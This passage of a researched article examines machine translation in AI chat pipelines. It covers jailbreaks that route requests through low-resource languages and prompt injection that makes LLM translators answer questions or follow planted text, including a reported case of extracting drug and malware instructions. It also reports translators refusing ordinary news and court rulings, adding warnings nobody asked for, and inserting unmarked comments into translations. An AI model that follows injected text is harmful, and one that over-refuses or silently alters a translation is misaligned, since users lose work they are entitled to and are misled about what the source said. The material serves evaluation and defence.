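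The invented 90% is close to the rates researchers have measured. An AI judge found that 91.9% of the round-trip prompts used by Zhou and colleagues kept their intent. A recent GPT model translated the requests in the web-page study from English, and another AI judge found that 93.6% of the Igbo translations and 98.0% of the Swahili translations kept their intent. The same judge found that 74.0% of the Igbo translations kept both their intent and their full meaning.

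Whether 88.7% is good or bad depends on how often the model would refuse the same requests in the user's own language. If that share is *d*, translation raises the refusal rate only when *p* is greater than (d − q) / (r − q). In the Llama-3.1-8B results, the model refused 98.1% of prompts in English, 96.5% in German and 17.1% in Yoruba, counting every prompt it didn't comply with as a refusal. With *q* still at 5%, a translator from Yoruba would only need to preserve the intent of 13% of requests to raise the refusal rate, while a translator from German would need to preserve more than 98%.

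### Why fewer refusals need not mean more harm

In the invented example, the model fails to refuse 11.3% of the requests. These are the 1.8% that it answered even though the translation kept their harmful intent, and the 9.5% whose harmful intent was lost in translation. The amount of harm depends mostly on the second group.

A translation model might turn a request to poison a well into a question about cleaning one. The model that reads the translation would answer, and a test that counts refusals would record a failure, even though the answer is useless for poisoning a well. If every request whose harmful meaning was lost in translation turned out this way, at most 1.8% of the requests would get a harmful answer, slightly less than the 2% that would get one if all the requests had reached the model in clear English.

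A translation can also hide the purpose of a request while keeping its subject. For example, a request for ways to contaminate well water might become a question about what contaminates it. The answer might then help a user who knows what they meant to ask. If this happened with every request that wasn't refused, up to 11.3% of the requests would get a harmful answer. The refusal rate would be 88.7% whether or not those answers were harmful.

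Poor translation sometimes reduces harm. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu when a machine translated the requests than when people did, and attributed the difference to translation quality rather than stronger safeguards.

A model's own weakness in a language can have the same effect, so the 82.9% compliance rate for Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba does not show how often its answers were harmful. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same model on different prompts and found no unsafe answers among 75 in English and at most 8 among 75 in any of five other languages, including Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that the model's rate of harmful answers was 23 points lower in Yoruba than in English, and attributes this to its poor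 understanding of Yoruba. In the same test, GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba well enough to do harm, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba.

In the web-page study, the four smallest models correctly summarised the goal of a harmful request 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in the four low-resource languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found a similar loss of competence in the answers. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were not refusals averaged 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages. Translating harmful requests into English makes the model better at recognising them, but also better at fulfilling the ones it fails to refuse.

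A reply can also contain a refusal and still be harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes replies that declined the explicit request but then gave related practical details, which the graders marked as harmful. For this reason Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests for which the reply did not help with the harm. It was 94.67% through the programming interface with no added instructions, and 99.53% in Anthropic's own chat product, which adds safety instructions. Both results exclude the separate guardrails that Anthropic adds in production.

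A service that connects a translator to the API gets only the instructions its builder writes, so the lower figure is the more relevant starting point. But that figure combines results from seven widely used languages, including English, and does not measure how the model handles English machine-translated from any of the other six.

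## Translators that refuse, answer or invent

A general language model used as the translator may, because of its own training, refuse a text it was supposed to translate, answer it, or add something it does not contain. All three failures can occur in either direction, so a builder needs to test the translator's behaviour as well as the answering model's.

### Refusing to translate

The GDELT Project, which monitors news from around the world, tried language models as translators. Its post *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* reports that the models routinely refused to translate mainstream news articles because the story conflicted with the values of the company that made the model. GDELT's older translation systems attempted whatever they received, however badly. A second post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, names the topics the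 models blocked most, including Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues and discrimination. Training intended to protect these groups therefore removed news about them. Neither post gives any counts.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) counts refusals for the kind of text most likely to cause them. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations. The researchers took 100 passages from its published criminal rulings, mostly about sexual offences or crimes against children, and had five open models translate them between French, German, Italian and English. GPT-OSS refused 7.0% of the time and Llama 3.3 6.4%. Apertus and Gemma 4 refused 0.2%, and Qwen3 never did, but Gemma 4 added a content warning to 26.5% of its translations. The passages were the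 most severe of 648 candidates, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models handle everyday text.

Refusals and warnings varied with the direction of translation. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added its warnings to 41.2% of translations into English, about twice its rate for the other languages, and English is the usual target of inbound translation. Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the target language. If that holds for other languages, a builder who writes every prompt in English should expect more refusals when translating out of English than into it.

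Rates on ordinary text are lower. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations in a standard test, and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. Both models are old. One English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech.

Translation models may refuse chat messages more often than edited text. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined what eight language models had produced for that year's WMT, an annual translation competition. Social media posts accounted for 68% of the refusals and news for 3%. Harmful content triggered some refusals, but some models also refused copyrighted text, or text made up of web addresses, emojis or code. Most models' refusals included a reason, but two models returned an empty output.

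If the translator refuses to translate a user's message, the answering model receives the refusal as if the user had written it. Suppose a woman writes that her husband beats her, and the translator outputs "I can't translate this content." The answering model might reply that it would be glad to help with something else, and she would read this in her own language with no sign that her message never arrived. If she had asked for help with a crime instead, the same failure might do no harm.

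If the translator refuses to translate a reply, the user reads "I can't help with this," even though the answering model may have written a full and careful answer. She can't tell this from a refusal by the answering model, and rewording her question may not help, because the translator is refusing the answer. The service's English records would contain the answering model's reply. Gemma's added warnings would cause milder confusion, since the answering model could take them as part of the user's message and the user could take them as part of the reply.

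Software can miss a refusal too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guardrail for many languages, used language models to translate harmful examples for its training data. One model refused in Swahili, and a filter that searched for English refusal phrases let the refusal through, labelled as harmless.

One way around refusals is to send unsafe text to a conventional translator. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) did this at NVIDIA while translating English training data into Hindi, as described in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*. Llama-3.1-405B translated most of the data, but a guardrail first picked out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, which went to Google's cloud translation service. The paper's reason is that language models often refuse such text and conventional services typically don't, though it reports no refusal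 rate.

This is harder to do in a live conversation. NVIDIA's guardrail checked English text, but a guardrail for incoming messages would have to detect unsafe content in a language such as Hindi or Swahili before translation, and many models are worse at this than at detecting it in English. The method suits outgoing replies better because they are already in English.

Another remedy is further training on translation examples. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta, used Llama 3.1 8B to translate toxic comments into English for a classifier, and the model refused some of them. After the further training, it refused less often in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the comments that a detector had flagged as refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

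Wuhrmann and colleagues tried two other methods on Llama 3.3. Telling the model in a one-sentence prompt that it worked for a court halved its refusals on a test sample. Removing the internal signal behind refusal eliminated them, but also made the model much more likely to help with harmful requests, which would not matter if the model only ever translated.

### Answering the text

Translators sometimes answer a question even when nobody is trying to make them. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts an English test for AI agents to other languages, gives an example in which the machine translation of a question included the answer, "Honolulu, Quincy".

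This can happen because a language model receives the developer's instruction and the user's text as one stream of words. The developer tells the model to translate what follows, but only training keeps it from answering a question in the text instead of translating it. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this weakness by placing an instruction in the text, which the model follows instead of the developer's. The instruction may come from the user or from a stranger who planted it in a web page or document that the system will read.

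According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its Translate service to its Gemini language models in December 2025. In early February 2026, a Tumblr user found that adding an instruction to the text could make Translate answer a question instead of translating it. *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of the tests on 7 February. Translate did simple arithmetic, named the capital of France, and identified itself as a large language model trained by Google. It answered one question about half the time and otherwise translated it normally.

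By 10 February some commenters on the post could not reproduce the behaviour, while others still could on a desktop but not on a phone, which suggests that Google was running more than one translator. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the replies came only from the new "Advanced" mode and that switching to "Classic" avoided them.

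Google had not commented when Android Authority published its report on 9 February, and Android Central's *Google Translate's latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* included no statement from the company. There seems to be no later explanation or announced fix. The LessWrong post adds that Google's reward programme for AI security bugs excludes prompt injection. Android Central thought the behaviour did no real harm. The Decoder's report is more worrying because it describes someone using the same technique to get instructions for making drugs and malware.

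Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) had measured this weakness two years earlier in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. They gave several families of models 817 questions to translate, with and without an added instruction to answer them. They counted any output that ended with a question mark as a translation, so even a model that merely repeated the question would pass. Adding the instruction lowered the average success rate from 90.4% to 62.9% for German questions into English, and from 73.1% to 48.6% for English questions into German. The models failed more often on English text, so outbound translation may be the weaker side of a pipeline.

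Larger models were not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT families came in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When they translated from English into German or French, their resistance to the added instruction peaked at the second or third size and then dropped sharply. Two later models of the largest size reversed the trend. In Meta's Llama 2 family, including one example translation in the prompt prevented the decline. These results are a reason to test a new translator, but all these models are now several generations old, so the results are not a guide to how it will behave.

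A follow-up, Miceli-Barone and Sun's *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024), compared different kinds of translator at the 2024 WMT competition. The table shows the percentage of outputs that an AI judge classified as answers.

| Translator | No attack | Direct instruction | More elaborate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6 | 46 | 39 |
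| Language models tuned to translate | 6 | 26 | 31 |
| Other competition entries | 6 | 22 | 30 |
| Commercial online services | 7 | 14 | 32 |

The 6% to 7% rate without an attack is nearly the same for every kind of translator, so much of it is probably the judge's error. Tuning a model to translate helped considerably against the direct instruction but much less against the elaborate attack. The elaborate attack also removed most of the online services' advantage. The "other" group includes dedicated translators, weak systems and systems with undisclosed designs. Only 62% of its outputs counted as translations even without an attack, so its results don't show how well a good dedicated translator would resist. Across all systems, better translators tended to resist better, but translation quality explained only about 14% of the variation in resistance.

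If the inbound translator answers a question instead of translating it, the answering model never receives the question. A father might ask in Swahili how much paracetamol to give a baby, and the translator might output a dose. The answering model would then see only a dose, apparently stated by the father, and might confirm it, correct it or ask what he meant. The answering model reads the translator's answer before the father does, so its safety training might still work.

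No later step checks the outbound translator's output unless the builder adds one. Suppose the answering model replies with a question about the baby's age before recommending a dose. If the outbound translator answers that question instead of translating it, the father reads an age, or perhaps a dose, that the answering model never wrote. The translator could also follow a planted instruction that the reply quotes from a document. In both cases the text comes from a model that the builder set up only to translate, without the answering model's safety training or the documents it had found. Such answers would be especially risky from a translator that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests.

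Planted instructions are mostly amateurish so far. Google scanned for them in an archive of public web pages, which excludes the major social media sites, and found mainly pranks and experiments. But malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Inventing content

Researchers call invented content in a translation a *hallucination*. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for hallucination built at Alibaba. Of the 17 language models tested, 16 failed on 33% to 58% of the items, and a small translation model from ByteDance failed on 84%.

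The test consists of sentences that language models had already mistranslated, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. Wu and colleagues had four models translate English sentences into 11 widely used languages, which produced about 16 million translations, or about 4 million per model. Three other models flagged suspected hallucinations, and professional linguists checked them. The English sentences behind the 5,435 confirmed cases became the test, which the 17 models then translated.

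The original 16 million translations are a better guide to ordinary use. The 5,435 confirmed cases amount to about one in 3,000, although the flagging models may have missed some. The rate was highest for texts of under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, which matters for chat because many messages are short.

The paper also counts output in the wrong language, untranslated text and endless repetition as "hallucination", along with invented facts. About two thirds of the failures by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, which a user would notice at once. For Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max, 69% of failures were additions. In one example, an English speaker mentions getting a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation adds that they bought it on Tmall, an Alibaba shopping site. The ranking of models deserves some caution because two of the three with the lowest failure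 rates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also served as judges.

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, found similarly low rates in ordinary news. They ran half a million English sentences through a Llama-based translator. An automatic detector for translations with little connection to the source flagged 0.01% of the German translations and 0.46% of the Chinese ones, and native speakers confirmed most of these. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucination more likely. The researchers then trained the model to prefer sound translations over its own hallucinated ones, which cut the rate by an average of 96% across five languages. The detector was designed for severe failures, so it could miss a single invented detail in an otherwise faithful sentence.

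The low rates for Chinese and German do not hold for the languages where builders most need a translator. Dedicated translators hallucinate too. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports that one version of M2M, a dedicated model from Meta, hallucinated in 12.5% of translations on average for low-resource language pairs, compared with 0.01% for high-resource ones. In 2026 the developers of HaloGuard still found repetitive loops in more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. Better data may help. In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) have released about 351,000 translations in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators marked the invented parts.

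Some additions come from how a model was trained to discuss sensitive topics. GDELT describes translations of Russian government statements about Ukraine in which the model inserted a sentence calling the claim false, without marking it as its own comment. The inserted sentence may be true, but a reader would think the Russian government had written it. Models also changed the tone, turning an attack on a politician into neutral text.

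Invention is the hardest of the three failures to notice, because the output is usually a fluent sentence on the right subject. If the inbound translator adds that a farmer has already sprayed her beans, the answering model will give advice for sprayed beans. If the outbound translator adds "twice a day" to advice about a medicine, the patient will read it as part of the advice. A reviewer who read only the English record of that reply would miss the error, because the translator added it afterwards.

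### Why builders still choose language models

Language models often translate better than dedicated translation services. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) cites a comparison in which the leading models beat DeepL and Google Translate in every language pair tested. The advantage can be large for figurative speech, as in the earlier comparison of Gemini with a dedicated service on Indian phrases for mood.

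Language models can also process a whole message at once and follow instructions about what to leave unchanged. Paul and colleagues chose a language model because conventional services tend to translate line by line and to damage computer code and tables. After filtering for quality, they kept half of the 200,000 examples translated by Llama for one stage of training, and 45% of those translated by Google. The difference is small, and the model that rated quality was based on Llama, so it may have favoured Llama's style.

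For common languages and harmless messages, these benefits probably outweigh the risks. The translator rarely invents content in these cases, and it probably mistranslates idioms more often than it answers a message instead of translating it. The balance changes for messages about violence, abuse or suicide, which are more likely to trigger a refusal. A dedicated translator would still translate such a message, but it may handle the figurative language of distress badly. Sending every unsafe message to one could therefore replace obvious refusals with fluent mistranslations that are harder to notice.

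A language model tuned to translate is a reasonable compromise. It refused less in Meta's experiment, answered less often under direct attack at WMT, and keeps some of a general language model's ability to use context. But tuning improved the detection of toxic comments in only 11 of the 17 languages that Meta tested, mostly those with plenty of digital text, and it could make detection worse in low-resource languages.

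## Refusals and warnings on the way back to the user

An outbound translator can damage the parts of a reply that protect the user, even if it only translates. A careful reply to a dangerous request usually adds something to the refusal, such as a reason, a warning, a safer alternative or directions to someone who can help, and a translator may get some of these parts right and others wrong.

### The parts of a refusal

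Suppose a father asks how much of his own codeine he can give his two-year-old daughter for an earache. The answering model might write:

> I won't suggest a dose of codeine for your daughter. Codeine can dangerously slow a young child's breathing. Do not give her even half a tablet. Children's paracetamol is safer, at the dose on the label and no more than four times in 24 hours. If she has already taken codeine, call emergency services now.

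The table gives invented examples of how a translation could damage each part, with the damaged version put back into English.

| Part | English reply | After translation | What the father may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I won't suggest a dose" | "I am unable to suggest a dose" | The service lacks the information, so he should look elsewhere |
| Reason | "Codeine can dangerously slow a young child's breathing" | Sentence missing | The refusal is a formality |
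| Warning | "Do not give her even half a tablet" | "It is better not to give her half a tablet" | Half a tablet is acceptable if she is in pain |
| Safer alternative | "no more than four times in 24 hours" | "every four hours" | Six doses a day are safe |
| Referral | "call emergency services now" | "contact the health service" | He can wait until the clinic opens |

The first error is easy to make because English refusals often use "I can't" for something the model could do but won't. A literal translation may sound like a statement about ability. Unless the service marks refusals separately from the text, the father can't tell a refusal from "I don't know".

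A referral can also be useless even when the translation is correct. The answering model reads the question in English, so it may give the number of an American poison helpline. The translation model copies the number, and a caller in Nepal can't use it.

The harm from a lost "not" depends on which sentence loses it. If the refusal becomes "I will suggest a dose", no dose follows, because the answering model never wrote one. The next two sentences still warn against codeine, so the father would probably notice the contradiction. If the warning loses its "not", he may read "Give her half a tablet", which looks like the answer he asked for. An added "not" in the referral could do similar harm. The paracetamol error may be the hardest to catch, since nothing else in the reply contradicts "every four hours".

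Current language models rarely lose a "not" in simple sentences. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models on sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and the models preserved the negation almost every time. The researchers also found an internal signal for negation, and could usually insert or remove a "not" in the translation by changing it. Random changes of the same size removed the negation in up to 8% of cases, depending on the model and language, but typically added none. If ordinary translation errors follow the same pattern, "do not give" is more likely to become "give" than the reverse. The test used widely spoken languages and no dedicated translation models, so it is only weak evidence that a service in Somali or Yoruba would preserve negation.

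### Measurements of translated refusals

There is very little direct evidence about what happens to refusals in live pipelines. The closest test comes from the dataset *AfriGuard*. The language model Grok 3 wrote English refusals, with reasons, to roughly 1,000 harmful requests for each of ten African languages. Google's translation service then translated the refusals into those languages, and reviewers checked that each one still refused what it should. They also checked translations of helpful replies to harmless requests, and corrected any faulty translations.

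The researchers evidently thought Google's output needed checking. The paper does not report how many replies needed correction or what was wrong with them, so readers cannot tell how often translation broke a refusal.

One published example is a refusal to write a phishing email in the name of the UN's refugee agency. The Swahili version begins *Lazima nikatae ombi hili*, "I must refuse this request", and keeps both the reason for refusing and the number of the Congolese law cited in the English. However, this text was reviewed before publication, while a live user would receive the translator's first attempt. Errors can remain even after review. In a harmless reply about registering a charity, the legal term "promoters" became *watangazaji*, which usually means announcers.

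The same project trained a small model to detect refusals. In the African languages, it scored above 90 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms. The detector could score this well even if the translated refusals were muddled, because it reads the request as well as the reply. Harmful requests always come with refusals in its training data, so it could rely on recognising harmful requests.

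In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a researcher read 100 refusals in each of 12 languages, using machine translations for those not in English, and judged that every one was still a refusal. This check mostly covered translation into English, where the basic refusal seems to survive well. The researcher did not check whether the details matched the original, so a softened warning or a wrong telephone number could have gone unnoticed.

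Nawal and colleagues had an AI judge label models' replies in low-resource languages as harmful or harmless, and then label English machine translations of the same replies. The two labels agreed for between 72.4% and 94.7% of replies, depending on the comparison. Some disagreements probably arose because the judge misread the original Igbo or Lao, so the disagreement rate is not a translation error rate. The disagreements are still a problem for a service that checks only its English records, because a reply that looks safe in English may look harmful in the original language.

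### Hospital instructions as a parallel

Researchers have studied translations of hospital discharge instructions far more closely than translations of chatbot replies. Patients in the United States receive these instructions when they go home, usually in English. Like a chatbot's replies, the instructions contain doses, warnings and advice about whom to call, and are translated from English. Doctors probably use more abbreviations than a chatbot does, which makes their text harder to translate.

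The most detailed error counts come from Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They compared professional translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families with translations by Microsoft's dedicated translation software. The hospital's informatics leaders had chosen this software over a language model because they feared a language model would invent content. Other professional translators graded both versions in 148 short sections, without knowing which was which. The table shows the percentage of sections with at least one error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

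| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Full sets, machine | Full sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

Some of these errors closely resemble the invented ones above. One translation of a plan for worsening symptoms kept the sentence "I do not feel good" but omitted the instruction to take rescue medicine. Another changed the tube that parents must check before each feeding into a "test tube". "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". A reader would at least find that phrase odd, but would have no similar clue that the instruction about medicine was missing.

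The graders were strict. They found serious errors in more than half of the professionally translated Chinese sets, so the gap between the machine and professional error rates is more informative than the machine's rate alone. That gap was zero in Spanish and 79 points in Somali.

Studies of language models report fewer harmful errors, mostly in widely spoken languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency-department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. The figures for Russian were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, according to the review *Beyond translation*. At most 6% of the full sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. An earlier conference abstract, *Accuracy of GPT vs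 Google Translate*, apparently describes the same study and reports that it used 50 sets.

Six percent is far below the 88% that Martos and colleagues found for full sets in Chinese. Better translators may explain part of the difference, but the definition of a serious error probably matters too. The Seattle graders counted anything that might delay care as a serious error, and many professional translations also failed by that standard.

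Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful translations of two instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese, often because they mishandled an abbreviation. No tool produced one in Vietnamese. The study tested only 12 translations per tool, four short instructions in each of three languages. A tool that makes harmful errors in 20% of translations would still produce 12 without one about 7% of the time, so ChatGPT-4's result is encouraging but doesn't establish that it is safe.

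Language models are also weaker in less widely used languages. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies...* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate translations of 20 hospital texts into six languages. ChatGPT-4o roughly matched professional translators in Spanish and Bengali. It did worst in Armenian and Somali, and its overall quality in Armenian averaged 2.4, compared with 3.6 for the professionals.

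When a professional corrected ChatGPT-4o's Armenian, the rating rose to 3.9, higher than for a translation made from scratch. Across all six languages, a corrected translation took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for a fully professional one. The time saved is useful to a hospital, but a phone service that answers within seconds can't wait seven minutes for a translator.

Earlier studies of Google Translate found the same differences between languages. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* reports that in 2019, Khoong and colleagues found errors in 8% of Spanish translations and 19% of Chinese ones, with potential harm in 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021) found that 82.5% of 400 translated instructions kept their meaning, ranging from 55% to 94% by language.

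This evidence suggests that a chatbot's warning will usually survive translation into Spanish about as well as it would with a professional translator, but will survive much less reliably in Somali or Armenian. None of these studies tracked what patients did with faulty instructions, so the harm is the graders' estimate.

### Why the user rarely notices

A patient with a puzzling leaflet can show it to a nurse. Someone using a translated chatbot normally sees only a fluent final text.

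Showing the English original as well would not help much if the user can't read it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read four Spanish messages from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. Two of the four translations contained errors. In one, "I stepped on letters" became "Write letters", which could lead a visitor to choose a wall of handwritten notes instead of a floor covered in writing.

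Visitors who knew no Spanish did not reliably rate the faulty translations lower than the correct ones. This was true even of clumsy English such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", which English speakers recognised as faulty in a separate check. This group had only 63 visitors, so the study could have missed a small effect. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy wording but not changes in meaning. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Many visitors relied on a translation without assuming it was right, because they could not check it.

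People whose job is to find errors do much better. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) classified 333 errors reported by evaluators and found that 98% were detectable from the translated text alone. However, that count excludes errors nobody reported, and a father seeking an answer about his sick child isn't checking for mistakes. Six of the eight undetectable errors were major. "Every four hours" would probably belong with them, since it is a normal instruction for many medicines.

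The museum visitors learned after each choice whether they had picked the right picture, and seeing the effect of an error made some reconsider using the tool again. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback. If the father gives paracetamol every four hours and his daughter seems better the next day, he has no reason to suspect that the original reply set a stricter limit.

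## Hedges and expressions of confidence in translation

A translated reply can have every fact right and still sound more certain, or less certain, than the original. Sometimes the translator changes the strength of the words. *ACES* (2022), a set of tests for software that scores translations, pairs a correct translation of a German sentence, "this freedom could end", with a deliberately wrong one, "this freedom will end". At other times the translator picks the closest word available, but readers of the other language take it as stronger or weaker than English readers would. A better translator can prevent only the first problem.

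### "May reduce" in French

The most detailed evidence that words change strength in translation comes from medicine. Cochrane, a non-profit organisation, publishes reviews of all the existing studies of a treatment to assess whether it works. Its authors use words such as "may" and "probably" to show how strong the evidence is. Cochrane's French centre translates the reviews' summaries, and since 2013 it has used machine translation that people then correct.

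*A functional approach to translation quality assessment* (Martikainen, 2018) contrasts two of these translations. One English summary states that flu vaccination "may reduce cardiovascular mortality" in people with heart disease. The French version uses *pourrait réduire*, which is tentative, like "might reduce". Another summary states that a treatment for adults with sepsis "may reduce mortality", which is translated as *peut réduire*. *Peut* can mean "may" or "can", so a French doctor might conclude that the treatment is known to prevent deaths.

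French translations often use *peut*, which is stronger than *pourrait*. Martikainen searched nearly 2,000 summaries and found "may" 1,634 times. The French text used the *peut* form in 49% of cases and the *pourrait* form in 35%. "Might", which is more tentative than "may", became *peut* 17% of the time. These counts are approximate because the automatic search didn't check which French word translated which English one, or separate possibility from permission.

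*Peut* is often a good translation. Martikainen counts it as a distortion only where the sentence says a treatment may do some good. If the sentence says a medicine may cause bleeding, the stronger verb doesn't make the treatment look more effective. In a chatbot's replies, using *peut* could overstate a remedy's benefits but would, if anything, strengthen a warning about side effects.

Other errors change the apparent strength of the evidence without changing a hedge. One summary reported that a yoga group "showed significant improvement" on a life satisfaction scale, but a human translator's French version reported no significant improvement. Another translation turned "only six weeks follow-up" into six months and left out "only", which made a short study look more convincing.

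Translation can also easily turn a report that studies found no evidence a treatment works into a claim that it doesn't work. French has a plain negation, *ne … pas*, and a more emphatic one, *ne … aucun*. Cochrane's medical reviewers objected to the emphatic form because it can suggest that researchers have ruled out any effect. Similarly, a chatbot user who reads that a vaccine has "no link at all" to an illness is getting a stronger claim than "studies have not found a link".

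A round-trip test would probably miss much of this, since *peut* goes back into English as "may". A feature lost in one translation can even reappear in the next. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes unusual word order that disappeared when Russian was translated into English and sometimes reappeared when the English was translated into Spanish.

### People, older software and DeepL

*Post-Editing Neural MT in Medical LSP* (Martikainen, 2019) repeated the counts with DeepL, an online translation service. DeepL translated 109 Cochrane texts into French, and master's students in translation then corrected its output. The table compares the uncorrected output with a larger collection of Cochrane summaries from the same research project.

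| Source of the French text | "May" translated as *peut* | Emphatic "no" in reports of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 54% | about 28% |
| Older machine translation, corrected by professionals | 45% | about 25% |
| DeepL, uncorrected | 89% | about 56% |

DeepL translated "may" as *peut* in 142 of 155 sentences (92%) claiming that a treatment may help. It did much better with "might", translating it as *peut* in only 3 of 20 such sentences. Martikainen thinks DeepL learned this use of *peut* from human translators and exaggerated it.

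The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepL, because professionals had corrected the older software's output. But the students' corrections made little difference. They changed *peut* to the more tentative form seven times and softened 6 of 218 emphatic negations. A reviewer has little reason to question a fluent sentence that uses a correct dictionary translation of "may." Professionals might have caught more, and DeepL has changed since 2019.

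DeepL occasionally dropped hedges. In a summary about a childhood speech disorder, it translated "shows some evidence of effect" as *démontre l'effet* ("demonstrates the effect"). In "There is evidence that burns treated with honey heal more quickly", it translated "There is evidence" as *Il est prouvé* ("it is proven"). Among 103 sentences that combined several markers of certainty, it removed a hedge in only three.

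When 147 French readers compared the original, biased translation with a neutral one in a survey, 69% of their answers rated the biased version as more assertive, 12% rated the two as equal, and 9% rated the neutral version as more assertive. Chatbot users see only one version, though, and the survey didn't test whether the difference would affect their decisions.

### Habits of the target language

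Translators may strengthen claims because the stronger version sounds more natural. According to a study that Martikainen cites, research articles contain about 3.7 hedges per thousand words in English and about 2.1 in French. French readers may allow for French authors' blunter style, and Martikainen expects them to interpret most such shifts correctly.

German shows a similar pattern. Kranich (2011), in *To hedge or not to hedge*, compared popular science articles written in English, their German translations, and articles originally written in German. The English articles hedged much more often than the German originals and used more words for mere possibility, such as "maybe". German authors preferred words for high probability, such as "probably". The translations lost some of the English caution but still sounded more cautious than the German originals.

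There is no obviously correct way to handle hedges when translating a chatbot's English reply into German. If the translator keeps every hedge, a German reader may find the reply evasive. If it adapts the reply to German habits, it may remove a hedge that the answering model included because the evidence was weak.

Translations don't always match how confidently people write in the target language. Chinese academics tend to write more assertively than English-speaking ones, so translations from Chinese into English ought to become more tentative. One earlier study found this in diplomatic interpreting, but Huang and Li (2023), in *Translatorial voice through modal stance*, found the opposite in applied linguistics abstracts. Human translators tended to lose the weakest hedges, and the English versions sounded more certain and more objective than the Chinese. The study left out hedges that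 the translators had added, so it may exaggerate the overall effect.

### Language models as translators

*Evaluating the translation of deontic and epistemic modal expressions in legal texts* (Su, Kwok and Liu, 2026) is one of the few direct tests of a language model. It compared translations of 50 Hong Kong court judgments by humans and by GPT-4, which is now several generations old, looking at words that express certainty, permission or obligation, such as "may" and "must". GPT-4 kept the basic pattern but changed the meaning or strength of these words more often than the human translators did, and it used a narrower range of expressions. The changes can go in either direction, so this does not mean that GPT-4 makes judgments sound more certain.

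Tests in which language models rewrote English text in English give better evidence about whether models make claims sound more or less certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and chest X-ray reports. The models had to paraphrase them, rewrite scientific findings in newspaper style, or simplify X-ray findings for patients. In one example, an X-ray report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. The paraphrase dropped the hedge and attributed the space to the disease.

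The researchers defined the change in certainty as

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

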